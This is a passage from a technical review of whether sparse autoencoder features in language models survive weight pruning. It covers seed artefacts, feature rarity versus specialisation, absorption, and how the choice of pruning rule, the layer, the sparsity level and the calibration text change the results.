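Borobia and colleagues don't specify which optimizer they used. If it was Adam, the usual one for SAEs, the artefact is weaker. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, counting batches without a gradient as zero. For a feature that fires in 2% of batches, this makes each update about seven times larger.

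Under plain gradient descent, the total update to a feature that fires 0.001% of the time would be about a thousandth of the total for one that fires 1% of the time. With Adam it would be about a seventh, assuming that all the updates to each feature point the same way. The rarer feature would fire about 410 times during training, and at Borobia and colleagues' learning rate, fewer than 100 firings with updates in a consistent direction could turn it by 45°. If the updates conflicted, it would move much less.

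Borobia and colleagues also reset silent features every 2,000 steps. Any feature reset to a new direction would lose its shared start, unless both runs drew the same replacement. But many rare features would not be reset, because even one with a firing rate of 0.001% fires about 41 times in 2,000 steps.

A bigger difficulty is that these dictionaries may contain few extremely rare features. Borobia and colleagues report that all 9,216 features were alive in every Gemma 3 condition. If they checked this on the 300,000 evaluation tokens, a feature that fires on 0.001% of tokens would have had a 5% chance of never firing and being counted as dead. A rarest fifth made up of such features would have included about 90 dead ones. Since none were reported, most of the rarest fifth would have to fire more often, perhaps on 0.01% of tokens or more, and would have received thousands of updates.

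So rarity alone probably didn't keep these features in place. A more plausible version of the hypothesis is that the low learning rate kept most of the dictionary near its starting point, while frequent features moved just far enough to lose their matches. With a cut-off of about 33°, a modest difference in movement could produce a large difference in survival.

### Which features reappear from a different start

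Most of the evidence suggests that frequent features are usually somewhat more reproducible across seeds than rare ones. This counts against the possibility that frequent features are simply hard for any SAE to learn consistently, which would explain the pattern without either pruning or a shared start.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. According to Lim and colleagues, Song and colleagues also found that features that fire often are more consistent across runs.

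Paulo and Belrose compared one SAE with eight others trained from different seeds. The features that fired most often tended to appear in all eight, and those that fired least often tended to appear in none. Between these extremes the pattern partly reversed, with many features that appeared in no other SAE firing more often than features that appeared in all eight.

Firing rate is a fairly weak predictor of which features reappear. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and found that firing rate alone predicted reappearance with an AUC of 0.610. The best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.816, was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to offer an SAE more alternative directions.

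In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs at each of two sizes on three small language models. They measured each feature's activation energy, the average of its squared activation, which depends on how often and how strongly it fires. The weakest features, which held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between seeds. The strongest, with about half of the energy, accounted for only 16–29%. This fits the other results, but they compared features by when they fire, and they prove that two features can fire on exactly the same tokens while having unrelated decoder directions, or the reverse.

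Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data suggests why rare features might be less reproducible. They trained four kinds of SAE on activations generated from 3,200 known features with widely varying firing rates. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, and all four recovered almost only the most frequent ones. If SAEs learn frequent features first, the data may have little effect on the direction of a rarely used dictionary entry, so its direction would depend more on its random start.

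The rule that heavily used features are reproducible has at least one exception. In some models, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the activations, and a TopK SAE can rebuild it from many different combinations of features. Delisle and Tan found that in five such models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no match in another run. This exception is unlikely to explain why frequent features survive pruning poorly, because the features that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, while the most frequent group makes up a fifth. Delisle and Tan also selected features by their effect, not their firing rate. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Borobia and colleagues studied, did not show the problem.

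These studies make it unlikely that ordinary variation between seeds produced Borobia and colleagues' pattern, because that variation would usually give frequent features the advantage. If SAE training is responsible, the cause would have to be training both dictionaries from the same random start.

Gerasimov and colleagues' work also suggests how a shared start could help rare features that do move. They found that unstable features rarely reappear individually, but that as a group they span nearly the same subspace in every SAE. Many sets of directions within that subspace seem to work equally well, with the seed determining which set an SAE learns. Two SAEs with the same start would tend to learn the same set, and rare features would gain the most because they are more often unstable. In this case, a match would show that the pruned model still used the same region of its activation space,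 which is a real form of survival, but not that rare features were individually more robust.

### The evidence against an artefact

Rare features lose their matches when pruning is heavy enough. In Gemma 3, only 22.5% of the rarest features survived magnitude pruning at 50%. In Gemma 2, the rarest features survived Wanda far better than magnitude pruning. If rare features always stayed at their starting points, the choice of pruning rule would not affect their survival.

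But this shows only that pruning affects the score, not that the score measures survival. A feature that is rare in the unpruned model may fire often in the pruned one, because pruning changes the activations and therefore which 64 features activate most strongly. Training would then move the feature in one SAE but not in the other. Heavier pruning would cause more of these changes and destroy more matches, including those of features that never learned anything. A shared start doesn't guarantee a match, since at 60% magnitude pruning the overall survival rate in Gemma 3 was 1.2%, below the 2.1% match rate between seeds on the same pruned model.

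Duan's frozen SAE is stronger evidence that some of the pattern is real, because there was no second training run that could share a random start with the first. But Duan's minimum firing rate excludes the features most likely to have stayed near their starting values in Borobia and colleagues' training. Any feature above that minimum would have been updated in at least 87% of their batches.

Borobia and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of the artefact explanation. If features survived because they were rarely updated, the rarest fifth should stand out from the rest, but usually the most frequent fifth stands out instead.

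The losses among frequent features could also come from how the activations were rescaled. The SAEs read rescaled activations, and Borobia and colleagues don't say whether they recalculated the scale of each dimension for each pruned model. If they did, and pruning changed the spread of some dimensions more than others, a learned direction would appear to turn even if the model still used the same one. A direction that never left its random start would appear unchanged. This would lower the measured survival of well-trained features, which are likely to be the frequent ones. Converting the directions back to the original units before comparing them would remove the problem.

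### Controls that would decide it

The quickest way to check for a shared random start is to compare the positions of matching features in the two dictionaries. Most matching pairs should have the same position if the dictionaries shared a start. If they started independently, a feature's position would be arbitrary, and only about 1 in 9,216 matching pairs in Gemma 3 would share one. Ghosh and colleagues' paper appears to contain an example of a shared start. It lists three pairs of matched features from two SAEs with about 65,000 entries each, and two of the pairs have identical positions, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started independently.

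Borobia and colleagues could also compare different seeds across pruning without new training, since they already have three to five SAEs for every condition. They could match the seed-0 SAE of the unpruned model with the seed-1 SAE of each pruned model and sort the results by firing rate as before. If rare features still had the advantage, a shared start could not be the reason. Overall survival would probably fall to about 3%, but the groups are large enough to reveal a difference of one or two percentage points. The comparison would be more informative if the SAEs were trained for longer or at a higher learning rate, so that at least 40% of features matched across seeds on the unpruned model.

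A survival rate for each firing-rate group also needs a baseline without pruning. One could train two SAEs on the same unpruned model from the same start, but with the training text in a different order or with different text from the same source. Suppose 95% of the rarest features and 60% of the most frequent matched between these two SAEs, and 85% and 50% matched after pruning. Pruning would then have lowered each group's match rate by ten percentage points, and nearly all of the apparent advantage of rare features would come from training. If both groups matched at 95% without pruning, the gap after pruning would come from pruning itself.

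The most direct control is to measure how far each feature moved during training. Researchers can recreate the starting directions from the seed, calculate their cosine similarity with the final directions, and repeat the survival analysis without the features that stayed within about 33° of their start in both SAEs. They would also have to account for any features reset during training. If excluding the unmoved features removed the rarest features' advantage, the original result would mostly describe directions that the SAEs had never learned.

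## Whether a rarely firing feature is a specialised one

Even if rare features survive pruning better, we can conclude that specialised ones do only if rare features are mostly specialised and frequent ones mostly generic. Borobia and colleagues assume this, and *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), which presents a method for training SAEs, also treats firing rate as a measure of how general or specific a feature is. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since a feature that fires on every third token is unlikely to be about one novelist. But SAE dictionaries also contain frequent features that respond to a single word, and rare features that seem to mean nothing.

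### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

The most frequent features best fit the assumption that frequent features are generic and rare ones specialised. Gao and colleagues inspected the most frequent features in several SAEs for GPT-2 by hand and found the same top two each time. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly later in the passage, while the other was active on about 35% and fired more strongly near the beginning. Features like these apply to every kind of text. Another recurring feature, active on about 20% of tokens, seemed to track repetition, but a random sample of its firings showed no clear pattern.

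In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some are plainly generic, such as those that track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, separate nouns and verbs from words like "in", or affect the model's confidence in its next prediction. Others are narrower. In the model's last layer, 21 features each raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A feature that promotes words beginning with R is useful in text on any subject, but has only that one function.

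Some frequent features are neither generic nor specialised. At layer 12, the layer that Borobia and colleagues studied, one feature fired on facts about a casino in one passage and on healthcare in another. Its partner, which points in nearly the opposite direction, fired on the search for a buyer in the first passage and on a press conference in the second. To test such pairs, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one feature or the other while the model continued a passage. A second language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For three layer 12 pairs that responded well to this steering, its judgement was uncertain for only 3–5% of continuations when the examples came from the same passage, but for about 71–76% when they came from other passages. These features may mark whatever topic is current, so their meaning would be specific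 within a passage but would change between passages.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain less than half of the features they studied, and their 10% threshold excludes most of the features that Borobia and colleagues call frequent. In the Gemma 3 dictionary, 64 features fire on each token, so fewer than 640 can fire on more than 10% of tokens. The most frequent fifth contains about 1,843 features, so its average firing rate cannot exceed 64 / 1,843, or 3.5%, and at least 1,200 of its features fall below the threshold. Little is known about whether these features are generic.

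Very frequent features often fire together, so an SAE may also be able to reconstruct the same activations from different combinations of them. Like the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied, this could leave a few features without matches but is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Features for one common word

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature of Pythia-160M that fires on "the". A feature like this responds to almost nothing else, but it fires often because the word is common.

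Borobia and colleagues would probably call a feature that detects one common word generic, since their examples of generic information include tokens that frequently occur together. But their explanation also requires generic features to depend on heavily shared weights, and a feature for one word may not. Detecting a word may take fewer weights than recognising a rare legal argument.

The same dictionary has a second feature, which fires on possessives such as "whose". In Zhang and Wang's sample, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together on only 7 tokens. Their decoder directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.74, above the 0.7 that Borobia and colleagues require for a match. Borobia and colleagues also require matched features to be mutual nearest neighbours, which makes a match between two such different features less likely, because each would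 usually have a closer counterpart. But this rule might not prevent the match if pruning had removed those counterparts.

Zhang and Wang also found that the features contributing most to the total activation are slightly harder to interpret. They gave a language model a description of a feature and asked it to rank three pieces of text by how strongly the feature fired, a task where random guessing would be right one time in six. In TopK SAEs, the model ranked the texts correctly 59.2% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, compared with 64.0–64.6% for the other quarters. In the SAEs they checked, a gap remained when they compared features with similar firing rates, so firing rate alone does not explain the gap.

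### Features that almost never fire

Early work on SAEs found many rare features that nobody could interpret. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a one-layer language model. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000.

Almost all of these features had the same encoder direction, which determines when a feature fires. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average was above 0.95, and 95% of them fired together on one input. Their decoder directions were scattered, however. Nanda could not work out what the shared encoder direction meant, and the features seemed uninterpretable, whereas six of the first eight more frequent features he looked at made sense. The very rare features also contributed almost nothing to the SAE's performance.

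An SAE trained from another seed had a similar cluster with nearly the same encoder direction. A reader suggested in the comments that these features were dying. Nanda's SAE had a penalty on activations, which pushes a useless feature to fire as little as possible. If one encoder direction minimises firing, all the useless features will converge on it, but nothing makes their decoder directions converge. The few tokens they still fire on would then have no particular meaning. Nanda found this persuasive, though neither of them tested it.

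It is unclear whether Borobia and colleagues' rarest group contains features like these. A feature that fires on fewer than one token in 10,000 would fire fewer than 30 times in their evaluation text, but it would still count as alive. Their TopK design has no activation penalty, so it may produce fewer such features. Because the decoder directions of these features are scattered, any that were present would be unlikely to match across two dictionaries unless both SAEs had the same random start.

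Other very rare features are extremely specialised. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 and discarded features that fired less than once in a million tokens. They found that these features often corresponded to specific tokens in specific contexts, and considered them too trivial to keep. Features this rare would probably never fire in Borobia and colleagues' 300,000 evaluation tokens, so we can't learn from the survival figures whether they survive pruning.

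Ge and colleagues also discarded features whose peak activation was below 1, because these fired in unrelated situations. This suggests that how strongly a feature fires may be a better sign of whether it is meaningful than how often it fires. The evidence is thin, since Nanda calls his impression anecdotal and Ge and colleagues give no figures for theirs.

Rare features can also look more specialised than they are. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Someone who had seen only the Socrates examples would describe it as a Socrates feature. Testing that description on a random sample of text would not reveal the mistake, because the sample would probably mention neither.

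### How general features become rarer

A general feature may fire less often than expected because more specific features have taken over part of its work. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on most words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" fires instead. They explain this as follows:

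1. To represent "short" in the obvious way, the SAE would need two active features, one for the initial S and one for the word.
2. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at a time.
3. The SAE therefore adds some of the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" feature.
4. The general feature is now redundant on this word, so its encoder learns not to fire there.

They call this absorption. To check it, they trained a simple classifier to detect an initial S from the model's activations. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's, about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for S when the model was asked for the word's first letter.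 Removing only the part of its direction perpendicular to the classifier's had no significant effect.

The word-specific feature therefore also encoded general information. Under Borobia and colleagues' interpretation, a rare feature like this is specialised, and its survival would show that pruning had kept specialised information. But pruning could erase the general part and the feature would still match its original self, because removing the "starts with S" direction entirely would leave a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.12²), or 0.993, between the two.

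Absorption also lowers the general feature's firing rate. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, a general feature was present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's version of the general feature fired only when the general feature was present without the specific one, which was on 20% of inputs. In a real dictionary, many specific features could each reduce the general feature's firing rate in this way.

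A general feature can also split into narrower ones. In another of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examined, one feature fired on words starting with a lower-case "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Each fires less often than a single "starts with L" feature would, although together they cover the same words.

### What else changes the firing rate

A feature's firing rate therefore depends partly on the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models that Borobia and colleagues pruned. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs that allowed fewer active features per token. Firing rate also varies with the training method. *Features that Make a Difference* compared three kinds of SAE that all averaged 32 active features per token, and their median firing rates were 0.24%,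 0.43% and 1.10%.

The choice of text can matter just as much. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens. They counted the features that never fired and those that fired at most about 200 times, or on roughly 0.002% of tokens.

| Features in dictionary | Text | Passage length | Never fired | Fired about 200 times or fewer |
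|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 tokens | 5% | – |
| 131,000 | The Pile, closer to the SAE's training text | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | – | about 10% |

Borobia and colleagues also used passages of 256 tokens, so features that respond to something late in a long document may fire less often in their data than in ordinary use.

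Pruning changes how often features fire. When Borobia and colleagues applied Google's SAE for Gemma 3 to the unpruned model, an average of 11.4 features fired on each token. After 50% magnitude pruning, the average fell to 4.5. In Gemma 2, 50% pruning with Wanda raised the average from 89.4 to 111.9.

Varying dictionary size is one way to separate firing rate from content. One could train a small and a large dictionary on both the unpruned and the pruned model, then find general features in the small dictionary that split into narrower ones in the large dictionary. If "starts with L" had no match after pruning in the small dictionary, but its upper-case and lower-case parts both had one in the large dictionary, specialisation would be a poor explanation for the loss, because the parts carry nearly the same information as the whole.

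### Measuring genericness directly

The simplest direct measure is the range of contexts in which a feature fires. Take equal amounts of text on, say, 20 subjects, and let p_t be the share of the feature's firings that fall in subject t. Then

effective number of subjects = exp(−sum of p_t · ln p_t)

This measure is 20 for a feature that fires equally in all 20 subjects and 1 for a feature that fires in only one. The same formula, applied to the tokens on which a feature fires, measures its range of words. A feature that fires five times can cover at most five subjects, so a fair comparison would use the same number of firings for rare and frequent features.

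The two ranges can disagree. The table shows what one would expect for some simple features.

| What the feature responds to | Firing rate | Range of words | Range of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the passage | High | Wide | Wide |
| The word "the" | High | Narrow | Wide |
| The first word of a document | Low | Wide | Wide |
| The word "short" | Low | Narrow | Wide |
| Citations of court cases | Low | Narrow | Narrow |

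Three of the five are rare, but only the last is specialised on both measures. The claim that pruning keeps specialised features is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of narrowness.

Researchers could also measure how specialised a feature is by removing it while the model performs 50 different tasks and counting how many get noticeably worse. This would help with features whose purpose is clearer from their effects than from the text on which they fire. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation, although there is no simple description of the text that activates it. Its effect is quite narrow, even though its range of contexts might suggest that it is generic.

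Neither measure tests whether generic features depend on shared weights. Testing this requires listing the most important weights for each feature and comparing the lists. If each list held the top 1% of weights, two random lists would share about 0.5% of their combined entries. If the shared-weights explanation is right, frequent features should overlap much more than that, and among features that fire equally often, those with more overlap should survive less often.

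Neither Borobia and colleagues nor Duan used any of these measures, and Hooker and colleagues examined the content of images rather than features. It is unclear whether anyone has measured how generic individual SAE features are in a pruned model.

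## How the pruning rule, the amount removed and the part of the network change the answer

Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survive pruning better. They removed scattered weights, all at once, from models with one or two billion weights, and examined one middle layer of each model. Other studies have varied nearly all of these conditions but have seldom measured the same thing. The pruning rule in particular ought to matter. Wanda gives low scores to weights on inputs that are large on only a few tokens, so rare features should do worse under it, not better.

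### How much each rule disturbs a layer

Pruning adds ΔW · x_in to a layer's activations. In their 2026 paper, Gupte and colleagues take the average squared length of this addition over all tokens and call it the perturbation energy:

ε² = average of ‖ΔW · x_in‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

The matrix Σ has one row and one column for each input. Its entry for inputs j and k is the average of x_j · x_k over tokens. The diagonal therefore holds the average squared size of each input, and the other entries show which inputs tend to be large together. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the final matrix.

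The three common one-shot rules minimise versions of this quantity that contain more or less of Σ:

| Rule | What it minimises | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | tr(ΔW ΔWᵀ) | Only the weights |
| Wanda | tr(ΔW diag(Σ) ΔWᵀ) | The size of each input, one at a time |
| SparseGPT | tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), approximately | Also which inputs are large together |

Sun and colleagues derived that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's score if one drops the off-diagonal entries and a small constant that stabilises the calculation.

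Gupte and colleagues then prove a limit on how much worse a frozen SAE can get. Taking square roots of their inequality gives a simpler form, in which "error" is the root-mean-square reconstruction error:

error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L) · ε

L is the most the SAE's output can change per unit change in its input. The theorem assumes that L is finite, which is true of SAEs with smooth or ReLU activations but not of the Gemma Scope SAEs in the paper's main experiments, which use JumpReLU. A feature in a JumpReLU SAE jumps from zero to its threshold value, so a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output. TopK SAEs have the same problem, because a tiny change in the input can alter which 64 features fire. The result is therefore not guaranteed for either kind of SAE, but it is still a useful guide to what matters.

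Gupte and colleagues pruned four models to 50% sparsity without retraining and applied published SAEs to them. The table gives the share of variance that the SAEs explained, averaged over the layers tested. This share is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained, so higher is better.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 94.8% | 55.9% | 87.1% | 90.3% |
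| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | 79.3% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.8% | 85.1% | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.4% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% |

Magnitude pruning did worst in all four models, though the choice of rule made little difference in Mistral. This fits the perturbation energy reported for Gemma 2 2B, where magnitude pruning produced about twice as much as the other two rules.

The theory is less successful at explaining the differences between Wanda and SparseGPT. SparseGPT had lower energy in the early, middle and late layers of Gemma 2 2B, and the pruned model also predicted text better (a perplexity of 141, against 212 for Wanda). Yet the SAEs explained more variance after pruning with Wanda in both Gemma models. Gupte and colleagues write that SparseGPT did best on this group of measures, but their table contradicts this for Gemma.

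One of their measures, the absorption rate, should rise if pruning destroys general features and specific ones take their place. In Gemma 2 2B it was 8.4% before pruning and 7.9–8.3% afterwards, depending on the rule. In the middle layers, however, magnitude pruning raised it from 6.7% to 7.9%. These are small changes for a model that has lost half its weights. But the measure covers only first-letter features, and it misses general features that fail without being replaced.

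Rules can also differ in which weights they compare with each other. Wanda removes the same share of the weights feeding each output, while Borobia and colleagues' version of magnitude pruning used a single threshold for all layers, so some neurons could lose nearly all their connections and others almost none. Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights within each output worked better in language models even when they scored the weights by magnitude alone. Part of Wanda's advantage in preserving features may therefore come from removing weights evenly across outputs rather than from measuring inputs. Borobia and colleagues did not test magnitude pruning within each output, which would separate the two effects.

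### Rare inputs and rare features

Gupte and colleagues did not split their results by firing rate, but their theory implies that a weight on a rare input may need to be larger than a weight on a common one to get the same Wanda score. For example, if Wanda measures inputs on a sample of N tokens, an input of size 1 on every token has a norm of √N. An input of size 3 on 1% of tokens, and zero on the rest, has a norm of √(0.01N × 9), or 0.3√N. A weight on the second input must therefore be 3.3 times as large as a weight on the first to get the same score.

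In general, an input of size a on a share f of tokens has a norm of a√(fN):

| Share of tokens | Size when active | Norm, divided by √N | How many times larger its weights must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.09 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs, so it has no bias against rare ones. Wanda should therefore remove more of the weights attached to rare inputs than magnitude pruning does, unless those inputs are very strong when they occur.

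This happens because Wanda's rule is designed to keep the average disturbance small, and a weight that matters on one token in a thousand contributes little to an average. Perturbation energy has the same bias. If a feature with direction v and strength a occurs on a share f of tokens, independently of other features, it adds roughly f · a² · ‖ΔW · v‖² to the total. Even a rule that minimised perturbation energy perfectly would give up a rare feature to keep a common one of the same strength.

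Superposition weakens this prediction, because Wanda measures individual inputs and a feature in the residual stream usually spreads over many of them. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens with a strength of 3 and spreads evenly over the 1,152 dimensions of Gemma 3. When it fires, it adds 3/√1,152, or about 0.09, to each dimension. If other features already give each dimension a typical size of 1, the rare feature raises each dimension's norm by less than one part in 10,000. Wanda therefore gives the weights that read this feature almost the same scores as it would without the feature, so the rare feature gets no penalty when it shares its inputs with other features.

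The prediction should hold better where the inputs are themselves inactive most of the time. A likely example is the second half of a feed-forward layer, whose inputs come from hidden neurons that may rarely activate. One could check this without an SAE by comparing how many weights Wanda removes from rarely active neurons and from frequently active ones.

The available data don't settle whether Wanda disproportionately removes rare features. Borobia and colleagues report survival by firing rate for both Wanda and magnitude pruning in four matched cases: Gemma 3 at 30% and 50%, Gemma 2 at 30%, and Llama at 50%. In all four, the rarest features survived better under Wanda, but so did the most frequent ones, because Wanda preserved more features of every kind.

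Whether the rare features' advantage was smaller under Wanda depends on the measure. The ratio of the two survival rates was smaller under Wanda in all four cases, but the gap in percentage points was wider in two of them. Comparing the odds of survival, which are less sensitive to how many features survive overall, the advantage was smaller under Wanda in Gemma 3 at 30% and Llama, larger in Gemma 2, and about the same in Gemma 3 at 50%. If Wanda has a bias against rare features, it is too weak to appear consistently in these results.

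### Which layers suffer most

Gupte and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of a model are the most sensitive to pruning. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, layers 9 to 17 had the largest average losses across all three pruning rules and eight measures at 25%, 40% and 50% sparsity.

This depends on the measure, however. The table shows how many percentage points of explained variance the SAEs lost at 50%.

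| Layers | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 9–17 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 18–25 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The middle layers lost the most under Wanda and SparseGPT, but the late layers lost the most under magnitude pruning. The average over all eight measures looks worse for the middle layers largely because two of them, which test whether removing features has the intended effect, fell much further than the rest.

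Perturbation energy was lowest in the middle layers under every rule, so damage to their own weights can't explain why pruning harms them. Gupte and colleagues suggest that errors from the early layers accumulate before reaching the middle. This is plausible, but errors should then keep accumulating through the late layers too. They answer that late layers specialise in producing the output and depend less on earlier layers. They have not tested this, and they say their theory doesn't explain the pattern.

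Removing fewer weights from the early layers, starting at 20% and rising to 60% by the middle of the network, lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT at the same average sparsity. The paper does not report whether protecting the early layers also preserves features.

Borobia and colleagues reported survival rates only from about halfway through their models. They also ran experiments at layer 6 of Gemma 3 but gave no survival figures for that layer. Duan found that far more features survived near the start of Pythia-70M than in later layers, so a rare feature's advantage could well be smaller in early layers, because nearly all features survive there.

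### The amount removed and the size of the model

The survival gap between rare and frequent features must widen and then narrow as sparsity increases, because both groups should survive with no pruning and neither can survive once every weight is removed. In Gemma 3, between 30% and 50% sparsity, the gap was already narrowing under magnitude pruning but still widening under Wanda.

A given sparsity also does much less damage to a large model. Sun and colleagues pruned models from the LLaMA family to 50% and averaged their accuracy over seven tasks:

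| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.6% | 47.6% | 59.3% |
| LLaMA-30B | 65.4% | 53.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

Removing half the weights with Wanda lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in the smallest model and 0.3 in the largest. Borobia and colleagues counted features in models much smaller than any of these, and four of the six versions they pruned to 50% could no longer predict text usefully. In a model with 65 billion weights, almost all features might survive 50% pruning, whatever their firing rate. A fair comparison between sizes would require pruning each model until it had lost the same amount of accuracy, rather than the same share of its weights.

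### Reading a pruned model with an old dictionary

Retraining an SAE for every pruned version of a model takes a lot of compute, so engineers would like to reuse the original. Borobia and colleagues tested whether this works by applying Google's published SAEs to their pruned Gemma models. The table shows the fraction of variance unexplained, so lower is better.

| Pruning | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
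|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 0.267 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 0.015 | – |
| Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 0.369 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 0.533 |
| Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 0.283 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 0.373 |

After Wanda pruning at 50%, the unexplained fraction for published SAEs stays below 0.025 in Gemma 3 but is 0.373 in Gemma 2. The lower figure was given "for Gemma models" as the reason to reuse published SAEs after pruning, but it does not apply to Gemma 2.

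The figure for Gemma 3 is also less reassuring than it looks. At 50% sparsity, the Wanda-pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, so it could no longer predict text, yet the SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance in its activations. A few very large directions may account for most of that variance, in which case an SAE could explain most of it by reconstructing little else. Borobia and colleagues' own SAEs, which rescale every dimension to the same variance, left 37% unexplained in the unpruned model, compared with 1% for Google's. This is consistent with a few dimensions dominating, although the SAEs differ in other ways too.

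Gupte and colleagues (2025) compared old and retrained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The retrained SAE explained slightly more of the variance (88.3% against 86.7%), but the old one preserved the model's predictions slightly better when its reconstructions replaced the real activations (0.989 out of 1 against 0.978). The SAEs differed in the same direction on the attention layer's output. The paper also reports similar figures for the feed-forward layer, but the two SAEs can't be compared there because the loss of the model without any SAE differs between the two columns of results, when it should be the same.

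They also pruned the SAE itself. Removing a quarter of its weights made almost no difference to the explained variance in the residual stream. At two of the three places they tested in GPT-2, they could remove up to 90% before reconstruction got much worse. They present this as a way to adapt an SAE to a pruned model that takes little compute. But if an SAE can lose most of its weights with little change in its reconstruction score, the score is too insensitive to test whether any given feature still works.

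This is a particular problem for rare features. Suppose the rarest fifth of the Gemma 3 dictionary, about 1,843 features, fire on 0.02% of tokens on average. Together they would supply about 0.4 of the 64 active features on a typical token, so pruning could silence all of them and barely affect the reconstruction. The results on reusing SAEs are therefore mostly about frequent and strong features, the ones that Borobia and colleagues say pruning destroys. But an old SAE probably could not reconstruct a pruned model so well if most of its frequent features had stopped working. More likely, many of them still fire usefully but no longer have a close match in a retrained dictionary.

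### The text used for calibration

Wanda and SparseGPT need a sample of text, called calibration data, to measure the inputs. Both rules give low importance to anything absent from the sample. In the 300,000 tokens that Borobia and colleagues used, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about three times. One that fires on one token in a million would have a 74% chance of never firing.

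Borobia and colleagues took their calibration text from the same collection as the text on which they measured feature survival. Wanda could therefore protect the inputs that mattered for the test text, an advantage that magnitude pruning cannot have because it uses no calibration text. Wanda's lead might have been smaller if the test text had come from a different collection.

The effect of a mismatch between calibration and test text is easiest to see with languages. In *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) pruned Llama 3 8B to 50% using calibration text in each of seven languages separately, and measured perplexity in all seven. The table compares calibration in the test language with calibration in English.

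| Test language | Wanda, same language | Wanda, English | SparseGPT, same language | SparseGPT, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 26.3 | 39.1 | 17.2 | 34.4 |
| Chinese | 24.4 | 26.0 | 17.2 | 23.1 |
| German | 15.0 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| Russian | 12.5 | 15.8 | 9.9 | 13.6 |
| Spanish | 16.6 | 18.9 | 14.2 | 17.3 |
| Swahili | 24.0 | 35.5 | 14.0 | 28.6 |

Calibrating in English raised perplexity in every other language, and under SparseGPT it doubled perplexity for Arabic and Swahili. The relative penalty was larger for SparseGPT than for Wanda in all six languages. This makes sense, since SparseGPT uses the calibration sample both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the ones that remain. Even so, SparseGPT beat Wanda every time when both were calibrated in English.

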